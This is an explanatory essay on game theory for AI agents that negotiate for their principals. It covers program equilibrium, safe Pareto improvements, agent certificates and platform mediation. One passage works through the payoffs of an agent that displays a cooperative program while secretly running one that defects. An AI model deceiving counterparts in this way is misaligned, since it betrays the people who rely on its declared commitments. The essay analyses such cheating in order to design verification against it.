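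*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) looks for a less fragile alternative to this program. One possibility is a program that simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each should cooperate without running a simulation 1% of the time. The chain of simulations then ends after about a hundred steps on average, always in cooperation. A program that always defects gets 2.02 on average against this one, well below the 3 it could get by cooperating. A hundred nested simulations are easy for a short program but would be slow and expensive for language models that negotiate in full sentences.

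An agent could also adjust its behaviour to the other agent's type, if it can recognise it. Kalai and colleagues describe a divorcing couple whose dispute is a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. The lawyers know each other's types. A flexible lawyer is never a worse choice than a tough one and does better if the other side's lawyer is flexible too, so both spouses should hire a flexible one. This works even if the two lawyers differ in other ways, but someone has to verify that a lawyer who claims to be flexible is.

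Displaying a false program can be profitable. In the prisoner's dilemma, someone who displays the copy program but secretly runs one that defects gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. Suppose 30% of the programs on display are false. An honest user of the copy program still gets 2.4 on average, more than the 2 from open defection, but a cheat gets 3.4. The cheat's advantage is 1 however many others cheat, so cheating will spread unless it carries an expected penalty of more than 1. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty for those caught has to be more than 2.

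Secret changes have the same effect on the contracts that Fershtman, Judd and Kalai studied, because the opposing delegate can't respond to a change it doesn't see. But Polo and Tedeschi found that public contracts can survive secret renegotiation if side payments to the delegate waste some money, and larger payments waste more. Even a small waste is enough if the principal designs the original contract carefully. A principal can give an AI agent a new prompt without a side payment, so a secret change would have to cost the principal money in some other way, such as a lost deposit.

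Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that others can check by watching what happens, without inspecting the agent's program. One example is "disarmament", a promise not to take certain actions. A dealer can see from the messages whether an agent has broken a promise never to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, but not whether it has a secret limit. Such promises can therefore restrain an agent's tactics more easily than its limits.

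### Keeping the contest but removing the damage

Even with perfect enforcement, two principals may not agree on a compromise. In the car sale, the buyer may expect the seller to give in, which would bring the buyer $1,750, while the seller expects the buyer to give in. Both then expect to get less from an even split. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that each side also has a reason to exaggerate its confidence, so asking them what they expect may not help.

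Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed getting around this disagreement with what they call a safe Pareto improvement. The principals change their delegates' instructions so that, whatever the delegates would have done originally, no principal ends up worse off and at least one may end up better off. The principals don't have to settle who should win.

In their example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts, which can send an army to demand the desert or use it only to defend the country's borders. If both demand the desert, there is a war. The parliaments can instead tell their commissions to send only an unarmed leader, and to treat conflicting demands as if they were as bad as war.

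| What the commissions do | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3 each | 1 each |
| Only Aliceland demands it | Aliceland 2, Bobbesia 0 | Aliceland 2, Bobbesia 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | Aliceland 0, Bobbesia 2 | Aliceland 0, Bobbesia 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1 each | 1 each |

The commissions face the same game as before, so they should make the same choices. The only difference for the countries is that a clash no longer leads to war. If each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. But the parliaments can see that the change won't leave them worse off without knowing how often clashes will happen or which country is likely to win. Each parliament's instruction must be public and binding, and must apply only if the other parliament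 gives the same one. Otherwise a country could send an army against an unarmed rival, in which case it would gain 5 and the rival would lose 5.

AI negotiators might do something similar when their limits are incompatible. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that first work out what their default versions would do. If the outcome would be wasteful, they switch to an outcome that is better for both. In the car sale, agents with limits of $8,500 and $9,500 could predict that they would fail to agree and complete the sale at $9,000 instead.

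A guaranteed sale could encourage toughness if the principals still choose their limits. If the sale is guaranteed at $9,000, a tough limit earns the buyer $1,750 from an honest seller and $1,000 from a tough one, while an honest limit earns only $1,000 and $250. Everyone should then choose a tough limit, so the commissions in the desert must keep treating a clash as a disaster. A human delegate whose pay depends on avoiding clashes has a reason to do so. A language model is less certain to bargain as cautiously over a pretend disaster as over a real one, and the guarantee that nobody loses depends on that caution.

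Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest a way to keep a clash as bad for the principals as a failed sale. In the car sale, if the two limits clash, the buyer would pay $10,000, the seller would receive $8,000, and an outsider would keep the other $2,000. Neither principal would gain from the sale, so neither would have a new reason to be tough. The outsider would pay for this right in advance. If one negotiation in ten would end in a clash, the right is worth $200, or $100 for each principal. The outsider must have no influence on the negotiation, because they profit from a clash. The principals also have to sell the right before they commit to anything else, or they could raise its price by making a clash more likely.

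The principals must still choose among safe improvements, since there are usually several. If the agents fall back on a fixed price, both sides would prefer either $8,200 or $9,800 to no sale, but the buyer wants the lower price and the seller wants the higher one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared several kinds of improvement in thousands of randomly generated games. Letting the players pay each other made improvements available much more often, but it tended to make it harder to agree on one. The principals may therefore have to bargain over which improvement to adopt, although each would lose less by accepting the other's proposal than by having no improvement.

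### Who would certify an agent?

All of these schemes require a way to prove what an agent will do. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose shared systems outside the agents that could provide part of that proof. An agent ID would identify a particular running copy of an agent. Identity binding would link that copy to a legally responsible person or company, without necessarily making the name public. Certificates attached to the ID could cover which tools the agent can access, how independently it may act and how it handles confidential information.

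A certificate could in principle also cover a price limit and how long that limit stays fixed. The same system could certify a flexible agent or an inflexible one, so it doesn't favour restraint by itself. Chan and colleagues hope that people will prefer to deal with agents certified as cooperative, which would give users a reason to choose them. This seems plausible for a dealer with many customers but less so for a supplier that depends on one large retailer.

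Certificates can also mislead. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe (later TrustArc), which certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One study found that sites with TRUSTe's certification were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Some properties of an AI agent may also be impossible to certify, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee how such a system will behave in general.

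Chan and colleagues also discuss commitment devices such as legal contracts, payments held in escrow and smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically). A car buyer could deposit $1,000 in a smart contract and lose it if they paid more than $8,500 for the car. This would be an inexpensive version of the bet made by Schelling's house buyer. But the program would need a reliable report of the price, and Chan and colleagues consider this dependence on outside information a major limitation. The buyer and the dealer could also avoid the penalty by recording a price of $8,500 and settling the rest in cash.

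Locking an agent's configuration also doesn't bind its user. Chan and colleagues note that a user may be able to escape a commitment built into an agent by shutting the agent down. In a car sale, the buyer could then phone the dealer or start another agent with a limit of $9,500, which costs almost nothing. To be convincing, the commitment has to cover the buyer and every agent the buyer might use. Identity binding would help because the dealer's system could recognise a second agent from the same person.

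The legal duty that Chan and colleagues mention, Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act, is much narrower. It concerns telling people that they are interacting with an AI system. A dealer who knows that a message came from software still doesn't know the software's limit. Google's A2A protocol gives agents from different companies a common way to communicate, but that doesn't prove what instructions produced their messages. It isn't clear whether any law or agent protocol in force in late 2026 requires principals to show their agents' instructions to the other side.

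Forcing everyone to reveal their limits might well make those limits tougher. A buyer who reveals an honest limit of $10,000 invites the dealer to ask for nearly that much, so the buyer would have a strong reason to set a lower one. It would probably be safer to require people to disclose the rules their agents follow, such as whether an agent may bluff or whether a person can overrule it. These facts help the other side interpret a refusal without showing how much the agent's user would pay.

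### When a platform bans a tool

A marketplace or regulator could restrict the settings directly, so the two sides wouldn't have to trust each other. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, argue for intervening before the agents meet. In their example, two parties use AI agents to bargain over a contract. Each chooses a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and player 2 can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes bargaining more efficient but also shifts bargaining power to player 2. The table gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

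| Player 2's agent | Player 1 uses the strong model | Player 1 uses the cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model, no tool | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Cheap model, no tool | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Strong model with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Cheap model with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Player 1 does better with the cheap model whatever player 2 does, and player 2 always does best with the cheap model and the tool. Each therefore gets 3.90, for a total of 7.80. If the platform bans the tool, both still choose the cheap model, but the total rises to 8.47, the highest in the table. Player 1's payoff increases to 4.62 and player 2's falls to 3.85.

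Player 2 has reason to object to a ban, since the tool raises its payoff by 0.05, even though it lowers player 1's payoff by 0.72. If player 1 paid 0.35 in return for the ban, the payoffs would be 4.27 and 4.20, and both players would be better off than with the tool. Without a ban, player 2 could take the money and still gain 0.05 by using the tool, so the payment has to depend on proof that the tool is off.

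The two players could also try to solve the problem with programs that read each other. If both used strong models without the tool, they would get 3.91 and 4.23, and each could threaten to return to the original equilibrium if the other did anything else. But player 1 would gain only 0.01, so even a small fee for checking the other's program would cancel that gain.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also show that a mediator can change behaviour by promising a payment it never has to make. In another example, two agents have to use the same message format. Ordinary language gives player 1 a payoff of 5 and player 2 a payoff of 3, a structured format gives them 3 and 5, and a mismatch gives each -2. The mediator promises 8 to a player who chooses ordinary language when the other doesn't. Ordinary language is then the better choice for each player whatever the other does, so both choose it and nobody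 collects the 8. To treat the players equally, the mediator can toss a coin to decide which format to recommend to both, which gives each an average payoff of 4.

The same idea would work in the car sale if the platform knew what the car was worth to each side. A fine of more than $750 for a tough limit would make an honest limit best for both, and nobody would have to pay it. But a platform can't tell whether a buyer's limit of $8,500 is tough, because that limit is honest if the buyer values the car at $8,500. It can see whether an agent has used a price tool, so platforms are better placed to restrict tools and tactics than toughness itself. Madmon and Tennenholtz add that bans can discourage useful innovation or lead people to get around them. Their payoffs come from formulas chosen for illustration, so we can infer little about real markets from the size of the gain.

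### A new agent that nobody uses

A regulator who adjusts the rules to suit the available agents can also become a target. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) describes a regulator who chooses between sets of market rules, knowing that two players, Alice and Bob, will then choose their AI agents strategically. The rules determine, for instance, whether the agents can exchange written messages and whether they know how patient the other side is. In one bargaining example, the regulator wants the fairest result and picks a market where Alice earns 0.49 and Bob earns 0.50, with a fairness score of 1.00.

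Alice then releases a new agent that both players may use. If the rules stayed the same, she would use it and the fairness score would fall to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to another market, where the score is 0.990. Neither player uses the new agent there, but Alice earns 0.52 and Bob only 0.46. Alice has gained because the agent's availability changed the regulator's choice.

Shapira and colleagues calculated the results of more than 50,000 such games, using data on how 13 language models had performed against each other. In about a third of the cases where a new agent made one player better off and the other worse off, neither player used that agent. The researchers added agents to the market without examining whether anyone would release them for this purpose, so their results show that the opportunity may be common, but not that companies are exploiting it.

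The regulator can't avoid the problem by refusing to change the rules. In the simulations, keeping the old rules after a new agent appeared made the regulator's chosen measure worse in roughly 40% of cases. A ban would work better in Alice's example. If the regulator can prohibit the new agent, as Madmon and Tennenholtz's platform prohibits the price tool, the original market keeps its fairness score of 1.00 and Alice gains nothing from the agent's release. But the regulator would have to ban an agent that nobody has used yet, based on a prediction of what Alice would do with it.
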